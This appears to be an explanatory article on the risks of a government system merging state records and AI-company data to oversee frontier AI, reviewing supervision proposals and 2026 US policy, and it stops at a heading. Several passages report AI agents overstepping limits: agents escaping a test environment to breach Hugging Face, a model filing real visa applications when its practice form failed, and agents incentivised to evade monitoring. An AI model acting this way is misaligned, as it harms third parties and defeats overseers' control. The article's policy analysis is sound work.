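# Risks of merging state and corporate data into one AI oversight system

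## What would a merged AI oversight system be?

A merged AI oversight system is a government-run system that combines state records with data from private companies and uses AI to supervise private AI. It would mainly oversee frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Some writers have argued for something like it, and parts of it already exist.

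The term "supervision" comes from banking. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the research group GovAI, Wills describes it as a combination of two powers. Officials can demand non-public information from a firm without first opening an investigation, and they can use their judgement about when to act on it. Bank supervisors read internal risk assessments, interview staff at every level and look at new products before they reach the market. Wills wants similar supervision for frontier developers, starting with a law that forbids certain activities, such as training a model above some threshold of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. A merged system would add tax files, border records and an AI that reads them, none of which Wills's proposal requires.

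### The four stages

The system would collect data, join it, analyse it with AI and act on the result. Four kinds of data would flow in.

| Kind of data | Examples | Whom it describes | Who holds it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| State records | Tax returns, border crossings, police files, laboratory and business licences | Residents, travellers, firms | Separate government agencies |
| Commercially available information | Location histories, purchases, credit histories, web browsing | Nearly everyone | Data brokers and their customers |
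| Developer data | Test results, incident reports, computing use | A few companies and their models | Frontier developers and compute providers |
| User data | Chats, account details, payments | Hundreds of millions of people who use AI | AI companies, and firms whose apps run on their models |

Compute providers are companies that rent out computing power for others to train and run AI. Commercially available information is personal data that anyone, including a government agency, can buy from data brokers. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, defines the term more broadly. Its *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) also includes data that companies volunteer for the government's exclusive use, whether or not an official asked. Unless a court order or a specific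 disclosure law applied, chat logs that an AI company volunteered might therefore count as "commercially available" even though nobody could have bought them. The narrower definition is clearer because it separates data for sale from data that companies give away.

Joining data means deciding that records in different databases describe the same person, company or model. A phone number, payment card or tax number can link the records. The intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security told outside advisers to the US intelligence director that it checks entries in CLEAR, a commercial database, against the department's own files to establish who someone is (ODNI, 2022). The office said this lowers the risk of mistaking one person for another. Joining data can also undo anonymity, since a buyer can often identify people in an "anonymised" dataset by matching it with a second one.

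Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, want governments to link records of where businesses have built AI models into their products, how people use those products, and what harm follows. Usage figures might show, for example, that many employers screen job applications with the same few AI systems. A bias in one of those systems would then shut the same applicants out of many jobs, and no single employer could notice the pattern.

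At the analysis stage, an AI reads the joined records. It might compare incident reports from several developers, look for a pattern across accounts, or summarize everything on file about one firm or person. A surveillance platform in Mali illustrates what current models can do with joined records, though it does not supervise AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that one subscriber, probably a consultant to Mali's state intelligence service, used the company's Claude models to build the platform. It covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks, matches individuals against the biometric civil registry and other state registries, and uses a language model to write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. The platform runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account.

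Oversight can lead to action against a company or a person. The supervisors Wills describes would begin with informal guidance and could go on to require changes, delay a launch or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. A government could act against a person by passing their name to the police, refusing them a permit or telling AI companies to close their account. Officials might make all these decisions themselves or let the system make some automatically.

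### Developer data and user data

Both developer data and user data come from AI companies, so a law that demanded "data from AI companies" would cover both. Officials can use developer data to supervise a few firms, checking whether a model passed its safety tests, what went wrong recently, and how much computing power a training run took. User data exposes the people who use the models. Stein and colleagues point out that users expect privacy and may type personal details into their prompts. They conclude that anyone who wants to monitor usage directly needs either people who consent to donate their data or techniques that analyse it without revealing who wrote it.

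Developer data and user data can be hard to separate. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask for figures such as the volume of AI requests by industry or region. Companies would compute those figures from user activity, but a total for the banking sector doesn't reveal anything about any one customer, so it counts as developer data as long as nobody can trace it back to individual customers. An incident report is meant for supervising the company, but if the incident is that someone misused a model, a full account may well identify that person and therefore contain user data.

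User data is also more scattered than developer data. OpenAI builds and runs the models behind ChatGPT and offers it to the public, so it has access to the whole exchange. When someone practises a language in Duolingo's app, which has used OpenAI's GPT-4, the usage data goes to both Duolingo and the company running the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a private machine, in which case no company has a record to hand over.

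### Arrangements that stop short of merging

Governments can supervise AI companies with much less. The lightest arrangement has developers send separate reports to separate agencies. Under California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, developers report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The text of the law, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, asks for four things:

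- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as one
- a "short and plain statement" of what happened
- whether it involved the company's internal use of a model

New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires the same four items, according to IRMI. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the law falls under a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Each state thus receives a few lines about an event, and those lines are not widely shared. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain California's reports through records requests, and that the versions sent to legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets.

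Reports of this kind arrive only when something has gone wrong. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large AI companies support, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Incident reports go from company to authority after a defined event, while information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions. A merged system would also be continuous, but the data would flow mostly towards the government.

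Outside auditors examine a company more closely but take less information out of it. A private body reviews the developer's tests and procedures and gives the government its conclusions, while the underlying files stay with the developer. The government therefore relies heavily on the auditor. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality without the right incentives, and that independent examiners need funding and real access.

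Officials can also examine the data themselves on company premises. They would read internal documents, sit in on meetings and question employees, as Wills's model allows, but they would use the company's own computers and leave with notes and findings instead of a copy of the data. Wills's model does not limit what officials take away this strictly. It includes regular reports to the government, and Wills concedes that officials who hold company information become a target for hackers.

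### An example with three companies

An invented case shows what these arrangements could miss. A person asks company A's chatbot for help making a dangerous pathogen spread more easily. A's filters catch the request, and A closes the account. The person then signs up with companies B and C, using a new email address for each. B's model helps plan experiments that the person presents as vaccine research, and C's model analyses data and edits the write-up. Neither B nor C knows what happened at A or sees enough to justify a ban, and no company sees the whole pattern.

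The parts of this story are realistic. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* observes that people who misuse AI seldom keep to one platform and may use different models at different steps of their work. A company may also ban someone without reporting them. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing Wall Street Journal reporting, says that OpenAI suspended the accounts involved but did not tell the authorities, and that the law did not require it to.

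Anthropic's 2026 report describes a close real-world parallel. In May 2026 one of the company's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries the company does not serve. When Claude was likely to refuse a question, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, and the same research could help develop vaccines.

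The better the person in the invented case hides, the more data a merged system would need to catch them. If A's ban comes with a real name and the person uses that name again, officials need only the ban and an answer from B and C about one customer. If the person uses false names, the system has to match accounts by payment card, phone number, device or network address. No one can tell in advance which accounts will match, so the system needs those details for every user of all three companies, and perhaps a broker's data to fill the gaps. In the hardest version, no company bans the person, because they give each one only a harmless-looking fragment. Only a system that could search everyone's chats at every company would put the fragments together.

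The system would use state records after finding a match. Most people who ask detailed questions about viruses have good reasons, and a laboratory licence or employment record would help distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone with no such reason. The system could search only the data that companies keep. The platform in Anthropic's case sent its traffic through a service that retained no content, so a government that wanted those chats would first have to make companies store them.

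### The three risks and their terms

A system with that reach risks surveillance of the public, concentration of power and a single point of failure. Officials could use data gathered for checking AI companies to watch the people who use AI. Whoever controlled the system could learn more about citizens and AI companies than any court, parliament or rival agency, and could use that knowledge against either group. Because all oversight would run through one system, a breach, outage or mistake could expose everyone's data or leave every AI company unsupervised at once.

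The usual legal guard against the surveillance risk is purpose limitation, which bars organisations from collecting data for one purpose and using it for another. Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later process it in ways incompatible with them. The regulation allows further processing for archiving in the public interest, research and statistics. Private contracts can contain the same kind of rule. Six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) share information about threats and weaknesses under an agreement managed by the Frontier Model Forum. The agreement permits nine listed uses of this information, such as testing models or planning for incidents, all tied to safety and security.

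Function creep occurs when such limits fail and people gradually come to use a system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Each extension looks small, but the system ends up doing a different kind of work that nobody debated. Wills worries that supervisors could burden companies by drifting from the gravest dangers into ever more areas of their business. The advisers who reported to ODNI were concerned about the public. They wrote that data bought for one purpose may later serve another, and that a privacy assessment made at the start may not hold for the new use.

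A single point of failure is a part whose failure disables or exposes the whole system. In the invented case, A, B and C each run their own filters, so if A's filter breaks, the other two still work. If all three relied on one government system to tell them whom to block, a fault in that system would affect all three on the same day.

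## Who has proposed such systems, and what is the case for them?

None of the main proposals is for exactly a merged oversight system. A few writers have described something far larger, in which AI watches the whole world. Most propose much less, such as regular reports from AI companies or a right for officials to read internal documents. The best arguments for pooling data come largely from writers defending these modest measures, which stop short of pooling.

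### Worldwide surveillance by AI

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to surveillance systems around the world and control of a huge number of robots. It would stop anyone from building dangerous technology while humanity worked out how to create a far more powerful AI safely. Its built-in goals would include ending disease and scarcity, avoiding anything a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it, and handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

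Goertzel argues that nobody can realistically halt technological progress, that small groups can do more and more damage, and that people are losing the ability to keep watch. Goertzel also argues that an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that reliably does good. The plan, Goertzel concedes, would need either the most powerful governments to cooperate closely or one party to impose it on everyone else. The designers might secretly program the Nanny to obey only them, though open and democratic development would reduce that risk. To the objection that someone might find a fatal flaw after switching it on, Goertzel answers only "Oops." Goertzel calls the idea odious, compares it with government, and asks readers to think about it rather than start building. The Nanny also differs from merged oversight in that it would answer to no government.

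Alexey Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny*, written around 2018, comes closer to merged oversight, because a state would run the AI and direct it mainly at AI developers. Turchin assumes that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe, so someone has to prevent its creation. He proposes an "AI police" built from narrow AI, meaning systems that do limited tasks very well, often because they have a great deal of data. Its operators would install monitoring tools in every research centre capable of dangerous AI work and look for early signs of banned projects. Turchin says intelligence agencies already do this, except that the AI police would have no blind spots.

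Turchin describes a violent route to such a system, in which a nuclear superpower first uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals and then takes over the world. He says that this is not a recommendation and that carrying it out could be dangerous and immoral, but concludes that it may be the only chance of stopping a hostile superintelligence. He also identifies a weakness that any central overseer would share. Overcentralised systems often have a blind spot at their own centre, and corrupt officials could use the AI for private ends.

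In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) considers the possibility that some future invention will let a single person cause mass destruction. Threats of punishment would not deter everyone, so states would need "preventive policing", the ability to stop anyone who begins preparing an attack. Bostrom illustrates this with an imaginary society in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what each wearer is doing, and human officers review whatever looks suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

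Bostrom does not recommend building such a system, and the paper declines to judge whether the benefits outweigh dangers such as helping despots prevent rebellion. But supporters of merged oversight can use its point about timing. The warning before an attack might last only hours or days, while a reliable surveillance system takes years to build, so a government would have to build it in advance and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler would only have to switch the system on. One possible safeguard is to require permission from several independent parties before the system can operate. Bostrom's argument supports monitoring the public for any dangerous technology, and applies only indirectly to AI companies.

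### AI that checks other AI

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni want AI oversight without a central overseer. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, published in Communications of the ACM in 2016, calls for "AI Guardians" that check other AI systems. They argue that these are needed because AI systems make many choices on their own, work in ways people cannot follow, and keep learning after release, with more changes than any human could track as they happen.

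Different guardians would do different jobs. One might investigate why a company's drones keep crashing. Another would travel with a self-driving car to make sure the car doesn't learn to speed from the human drivers around it. An "enforcer" could warn a military contractor that had been hacked repeatedly and, if the contractor ignored the warnings, alert its clients or suspend its security clearance. A guardian doesn't have to be more intelligent than the system it checks, just as a circuit breaker is much simpler than the wiring it protects.

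Manufacturers, owners and users would run many of these guardians. Courts and police would use others, for example to establish who was to blame for an accident. Every guardian would have an off switch, and people would have the final say. The Etzionis propose that AI supervise AI, but they don't propose that a government gather the guardians' records in one place.

### Supervision, monitoring and reporting

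Bennett extends Wills's model in an essay on "dedicated continuous supervision". Under this arrangement each frontier developer would have its own team of officials, who would receive information all the time instead of waiting for the next inspection. They could ask for any evidence that the company's safety staff use or ought to use. Bennett's list includes:

- chains of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers
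- logs of what models write, with customers' identities removed
- versions of models that do not refuse dangerous requests
- evidence about a model's inner workings, up to full access to the model
- training data in some cases, for instance to check whether someone has tampered with it

Part of the monitoring would be automatic. Software inside a company's systems could flag unusual patterns, or officials could follow data from the company's own monitoring, much as the US body FINRA uses software to watch securities trading. Human supervisors would investigate more deeply. Leicht's proposal in *Send Them In* relies more on people. A few staff from an outside organisation would always be present at a company such as OpenAI, reading internal messages, looking through logs and asking executives for interviews.

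Stein and colleagues propose that governments collect less from each company but connect the information across companies. Governments might ask companies how much their AI services are used, how often the services fail, how much AI applications use tools such as web browsers, and how many requests the companies decline and accounts they close. A company that must publish figures on misuse, however, may prefer to detect less of it. The most sensitive item is anonymised chat logs, which companies would share only with users' consent.

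Other proposals rely on compute providers. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites two of them, a "know-your-customer" scheme and *Governing through the cloud*. Under know-your-customer rules, which come from banking, a compute provider would identify customers renting very large amounts of computing power and report them to the government. The government could then find developers that had not come forward. Officials might not need to see the customers' code or data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents software that recognises AI training from hardware measurements, and describes this kind of monitoring as a step towards minimally invasive regulation.

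Some plans rely mainly on disclosure. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that developers report their models' capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, with legal protection for whistleblowers. Governments would use the reports to decide when to restrain AI development, ideally before models became so dangerous that someone had to monitor their everyday use. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the US advocacy group ARI, proposes that developers tell the federal government in confidence how far AI has taken over their own research. They would report every quarter, and within four business days of any major change. Accredited private firms would check their compliance.

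One of the oldest proposals would also require the least from companies. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) propose that governments track research papers, test results and AI products on the market. They specify that officials would not seek more access to company information than an ordinary customer could get. When testing products for bias, officials would use existing datasets instead of gathering new ones that might invade privacy. The one partial exception is security, where companies and governments might share confidential information about emerging threats.

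### From these proposals to a merged system

Each proposal would need at least one further step to become a merged system, and none of the authors argues for taking it.

| Proposal | Step that would turn it into a merged system |
|---|---|
| The Etzionis | Put the guardians under one government agency, pool their records and add state files |
| Bennett | Restore customers' identities in the logs and match them with state records |
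| Wills | Copy what supervisors read into a permanent database that also holds state files, and have AI search it |
| Stein and colleagues | Replace totals and consenting users' anonymised chats with records of named people |
| Compute-provider reports | Join customer names to tax, border and police files, and let AI choose whom to investigate |
| ARI | Add user data to the confidential filings and combine them with state records |
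| Whittlestone and Clark | Give the monitoring office the privileged company access that they rule out, then link it to state files |

Several of these steps would need little new technology. For example, once officials regularly receive anonymised logs, a new law could require companies to leave the names in. Whittlestone and Clark see it as an advantage that governments could reuse monitoring infrastructure for different purposes. They mean that officials could change which aspects of AI they measure, but the same flexibility would help a government that wanted to monitor people.

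### The case for pooling

A supporter of merged oversight could combine arguments from these proposals into a stronger case than any one of them offers. Some dangers become visible only when someone puts company and government data together. An AI company knows what its model did and which account asked for it, while a government knows who holds a laboratory licence and who has just crossed the border.

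Looking at one company at a time may not be enough either, because a person can divide a dangerous project among several companies, and an AI agent can escape from one company and attack another. By the time an inspector visits, the model may have changed and the damage may be done. People could never read all the relevant records, even if they had them. The government therefore needs to combine the companies' data with its own, keep it constantly updated, and have an AI read it. By Bostrom's reasoning, it also needs to build this system before the emergency, because there will be no time afterwards.

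The case for pooling state and corporate data depends on four claims, which concern what companies know, harm that spans more than one company, the speed of AI and the volume of data. All four are largely true, but some support pooling much more strongly than others.

### Companies know more than governments

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) observes that much of the best information about the automation of AI research stays inside the companies. *The Closing Window* warns that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. Whittlestone and Clark predicted in 2021 that the knowledge gap would widen unless governments began monitoring, and that surprised officials would then make hurried, badly informed laws.

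However, the data governments lack is mostly developer data. Tax and border records would not help an official judge whether a new model can design a pathogen, and chats with older models would not help much if the new one is unreleased. Governments can also learn a good deal by testing systems from outside. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems from a range of companies and found that their performance differed significantly across demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark use this work as a model for continuous monitoring.

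Even with the data, officials would struggle to judge from test results how great the danger is. *The Closing Window* acknowledges that standard tests often miss important capabilities and that research into how AI might cause catastrophe is at an early stage. Bennett adds that supervisors rely on companies to select and organise information, which gives companies chances to hide things. A merged system would have the same weakness if companies decided what their software recorded.

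### Harm crosses company boundaries

Recent events support this claim. The covert platform that Anthropic discovered sent some questions to a competitor's model. LawAI (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Investigators of the Hugging Face breach would want records from both companies, but they would not need anyone's tax file. Banking offers a precedent for examining such problems without a single database. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics said supervisors had looked at banks one by one and missed dangers that arose between them. Bennett writes that supervisors responded by testing how each bank would cope with trouble at the others and by examining several banks at once on the same theme. An AI supervisor could likewise ask every frontier developer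 the same question in the same week.

The argument for pooling is stronger when people deliberately evade detection, as the operator of the covert platform did. A warning about an old name does little against someone using a new one, but matching every user's payment cards and devices across companies might catch that person. Someone who uses a separate card and device for each account could still avoid a match. The system would therefore be best at tracking ordinary users, who have no reason to evade it.

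### AI changes faster than inspectors visit

Many risks from AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, appear only once the agents are in use. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act relies largely on reports that companies make before a product reaches the market. Companies must update these documents later, but periodic updates might not let regulators monitor agents effectively. Bennett expects the most serious future risks to arise earlier, when a company uses an unreleased model for its own research. IFP, a US think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

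This is a good reason for frequent contact with companies, but that contact need not be a live feed into a government database. ARI's deadline of four business days is much shorter than a quarterly cycle, and Leicht's proposed resident outsiders could notice a problem the same day. Automatic monitoring is faster still, but it works only when data arrives in a standard form. Bennett warns that automatic monitoring misses much of the unexpected information that people find by asking questions.

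*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) considers having either companies or regulators monitor what AI agents do. It notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, may encourage agents to get around monitoring to reach their goals. Having the government monitor agents instead of companies would not remove that incentive.

Officials then have to act on what they find. Under ARI's plan, the government would go to court to block a dangerous system. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) instead calls for a mandatory evaluation before release by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that CAISI could not stop a release and a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. Faster data would not shorten a court case or give CAISI more staff. A government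 could save time by letting a merged system act automatically, but its mistakes would then take effect before anyone checked them.

### There is too much for people to read

Etzioni and Etzioni argue in *Keeping AI Legal* that auditors, inspectors and police cannot keep AI within the law without help from other AI. Bennett agrees that even a team of dozens could not directly analyse everything a company knows. This is a convincing case for giving supervisors AI tools.

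How much overseers must read depends on what they collect. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. A team of that size could closely study a developer's main test results and incident reports, particularly with AI to search and summarise them. It would not need to check every transaction or chat. The Federal Reserve mainly judges whether a bank manages its own risks well, and examines the underlying data on important questions or when it suspects the bank's account is misleading.

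There is too much user data for any government to hire enough people to read it, but an AI can read the data where it is already stored. AI companies already search chats for misuse, and Stein and colleagues note that these searches are largely automated and that few employees can see the text. Officials could test how well those searches work, or run their own search on the company's computers. The volume of data is therefore a reason to use AI for oversight, whether or not the government holds a copy.

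### The drawbacks that Wills concedes

Wills favours supervision but lists several ways it can go wrong. Supervisors may become too deferential to the companies, a mild form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. The risk is greater when those firms pay much higher salaries than the government. Supervisors could also be too forceful and hold back useful inventions. Their wide discretion may lead to arbitrary or biased decisions, and companies may not know how to comply. Wills also lists function creep and hacking as dangers, but believes that careful design and good hiring can keep all these risks in check, and that none defeats the case for supervision.

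Bennett is more worried about capture, the one problem that tends to be worse under supervision than under other kinds of regulation. Supervisors often promise companies confidentiality in return for cooperation, so outsiders cannot easily see whether the supervisors are too lenient. Bennett repeats several remedies that Wills has collected. Supervisors can rotate to a different company at least every five years, wait several years before taking a job with a firm they supervised, and share the work with overlapping agencies. To reduce the risk from hackers, Bennett would have officials examine a model's internals at the company's offices without taking a copy away. A single merged system would conflict with two of these protections, since it would replace overlapping agencies with one overseer and store copies of sensitive data in one place.

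Wills's full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), argues that governments should use supervision only if no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. Wills concludes that supervision of frontier AI meets these conditions. A merged system would have to meet them too, with ordinary supervision as one of the alternatives. Its supporters would need to identify a grave danger that joined state and user records would reveal, but that officials would miss even if they could read a company's documents, question its staff and search its files with AI. The strongest candidate is a person who works through several companies under false names.

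## How much of this exists in late 2026?

As far as the public record shows, no government runs a merged oversight system in late 2026. Governments have got furthest with the first of the four stages, collecting data. California, the European Union and China require AI companies to hand over developer data, and the US federal government has begun to ask for it. The EU and China can also act on what they learn by fining a company or keeping its service off the market. The two middle stages seem to be missing everywhere. No government is publicly known to match AI companies' filings with tax, border or police records, or to have an AI read the combined files.

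Mali's platform already joins state records and has a language model summarise them, so technology is not what holds governments back. A simpler explanation for the delay in the United States is that federal officials have only just started collecting data.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears as SpaceX in the White House's later lists. The document is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company should set up:

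- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and that keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor who assesses the controls as well
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

In this description, all the reports go to the company's own board and none to the government, so a company could keep every promise in the Accord without any federal official seeing its test results. Companies therefore commit to less under the Accord than under the outside auditing described earlier, in which the auditor at least gives officials its conclusions.

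The Accord's promises are also voluntary and create no legal duties, though the signatories accepted that governments might one day turn them into law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models, and praised the companies for policing themselves. He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. These agencies mostly pursue criminals and foreign threats, so they would probably be more interested in user data than in a developer's test results.

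The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to the five listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. None of the deadlines is for finishing an audit.

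Much of what the controls will cover is also undecided. They are meant to monitor how models behave in "critical areas", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Faisal (2026), writing for a small technology site in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that nobody has defined those areas and that companies face no penalty for missing a date. Faisal also reports that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum instead of separately with each one. If so, an industry body would control much of the information the government receives. Officials might then not need to build their own database, or the forum could become the easiest place to connect one.

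### The task force

Trump announced the task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research and engineering. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries as members.

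Although its members are senior, the task force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Congress has not given it power to demand documents or punish companies, though some of its members run agencies that have such powers. The task force is also supposed to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

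The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. That started a 120-day term, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, which would run out on February 12, 2027. By the end of it, the task force has to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and say what the federal government should be responsible for. The members asked the president's science advisers for a separate study of three subjects:

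- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses
- "model control and accountability"

They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the Accord. Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory body for safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

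In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating what frontier models can do but chose not to publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Secrecy may be sensible if the framework describes how to test for dangerous abilities, but it also keeps the public from learning what data the tests produce and which agencies receive it.

### Reporting incidents to the federal government

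The federal government's main plan for collecting data began with a failed test of an Anthropic model, which was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy did not load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way during May and August 2026, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and made it public in October.

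The task force responded that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm quickly. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". At the October 15 meeting, they put Michael in charge of building a channel for these reports, which Stan said should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary advice on preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training.

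It is unclear how far companies are free to ignore the task force. The title of *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) suggests that the demand for immediate disclosure raised questions at once. A task force without statutory authority cannot create a legal duty by announcing one. In mid-November, *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) still described a reporting regime as something Congress could introduce.

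Officials have other ways to apply pressure. Michael said in an interview that the government could use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. A company that sells its models abroad might well treat a request from him as an order. Companies that cooperate may also be rewarded, since the task force has urged agencies to limit the liability of those that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a page on the website of the software vendor Emergent.

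Most of what the channel is meant to carry would be developer data, such as an account of how a model escaped from a test. But users are usually the ones who find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. A jailbreak report could describe only the method, or it could also include the user's name, payment details and chats. The government has not said publicly which it wants, where it will store the reports, how long it will keep them, or whether intelligence agencies and police may search them.

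These details matter more because Michael works at the Pentagon and Clayton oversees agencies that already buy personal data and match it with their own files. ODNI's definition of commercially available information can cover volunteered data, so an intelligence agency that received users' chats through the channel might handle them under its rules for purchased data. There is no public evidence that anyone plans this, but no published rule for the channel forbids it.

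### What the states can pass on

California's SB 53 has a firmer legal basis than the federal channel, but officials are still working out how to apply it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services incident reports and, every three months by default, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

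SB 53 also lets state officials pass incident reports to the federal government. They must first consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety and national security. So developer data from California could reach Washington even if a company never used Michael's channel. This is the clearest legal route in the United States for combining AI oversight data from different governments, but it is narrow because the reports are short and mostly concern companies.

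### Two proposals from Americans for Responsible Innovation

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made two proposals in 2026 that would increase the flow of information. One is the plan for confidential reports on how much of developers' own research AI has taken over. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, notes that the plan came as Clayton's task force was shaping the government's relationship with developers. The plan would fill a gap, because the Accord's four layers do not require companies to tell the government anything about automated research. The reports would contain developer data, and officials would not need to know who uses the models.

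ARI's other proposal is for the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, the category that includes dams, nuclear facilities and hospitals. In an August report, ARI argued that AI has become part of almost every existing kind of critical infrastructure and should count as a new kind. It wants the president to make the change through a national security memorandum.

Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, writes that the designation would let AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about US citizens. Boguslaw's sources expect this to lead mainly to more surveillance of people who criticise AI. For example, a company might give the FBI the names of people planning a protest at a data centre, and the FBI might tell the company what it already knew about them.

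This prediction comes from unnamed sources, and Boguslaw presents the campaign as the work of industry groups. That description doesn't fit ARI well, since its disclosure plan would place new burdens on the largest AI companies. Supporters of the designation can also point to recent software outages in aviation and banking, reportedly caused by rushed repairs to flaws that AI had discovered. Boguslaw concedes that the outages may seem to strengthen the case for protecting AI sites, but considers that support superficial.

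Sharing could resemble what the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 already allows. Under that law, companies can volunteer security information to the Department of Homeland Security, which keeps it out of public records requests. Police can use this information in criminal investigations, but regulators generally cannot use it against the company that supplied it. If AI companies sent in reports this way, officials might be able to use them to prosecute a member of the public but not to supervise the company. The law may already cover some AI data centres, so the designation might mainly change how often companies share information, rather than what they are allowed to share.

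### Customers who rent computing power
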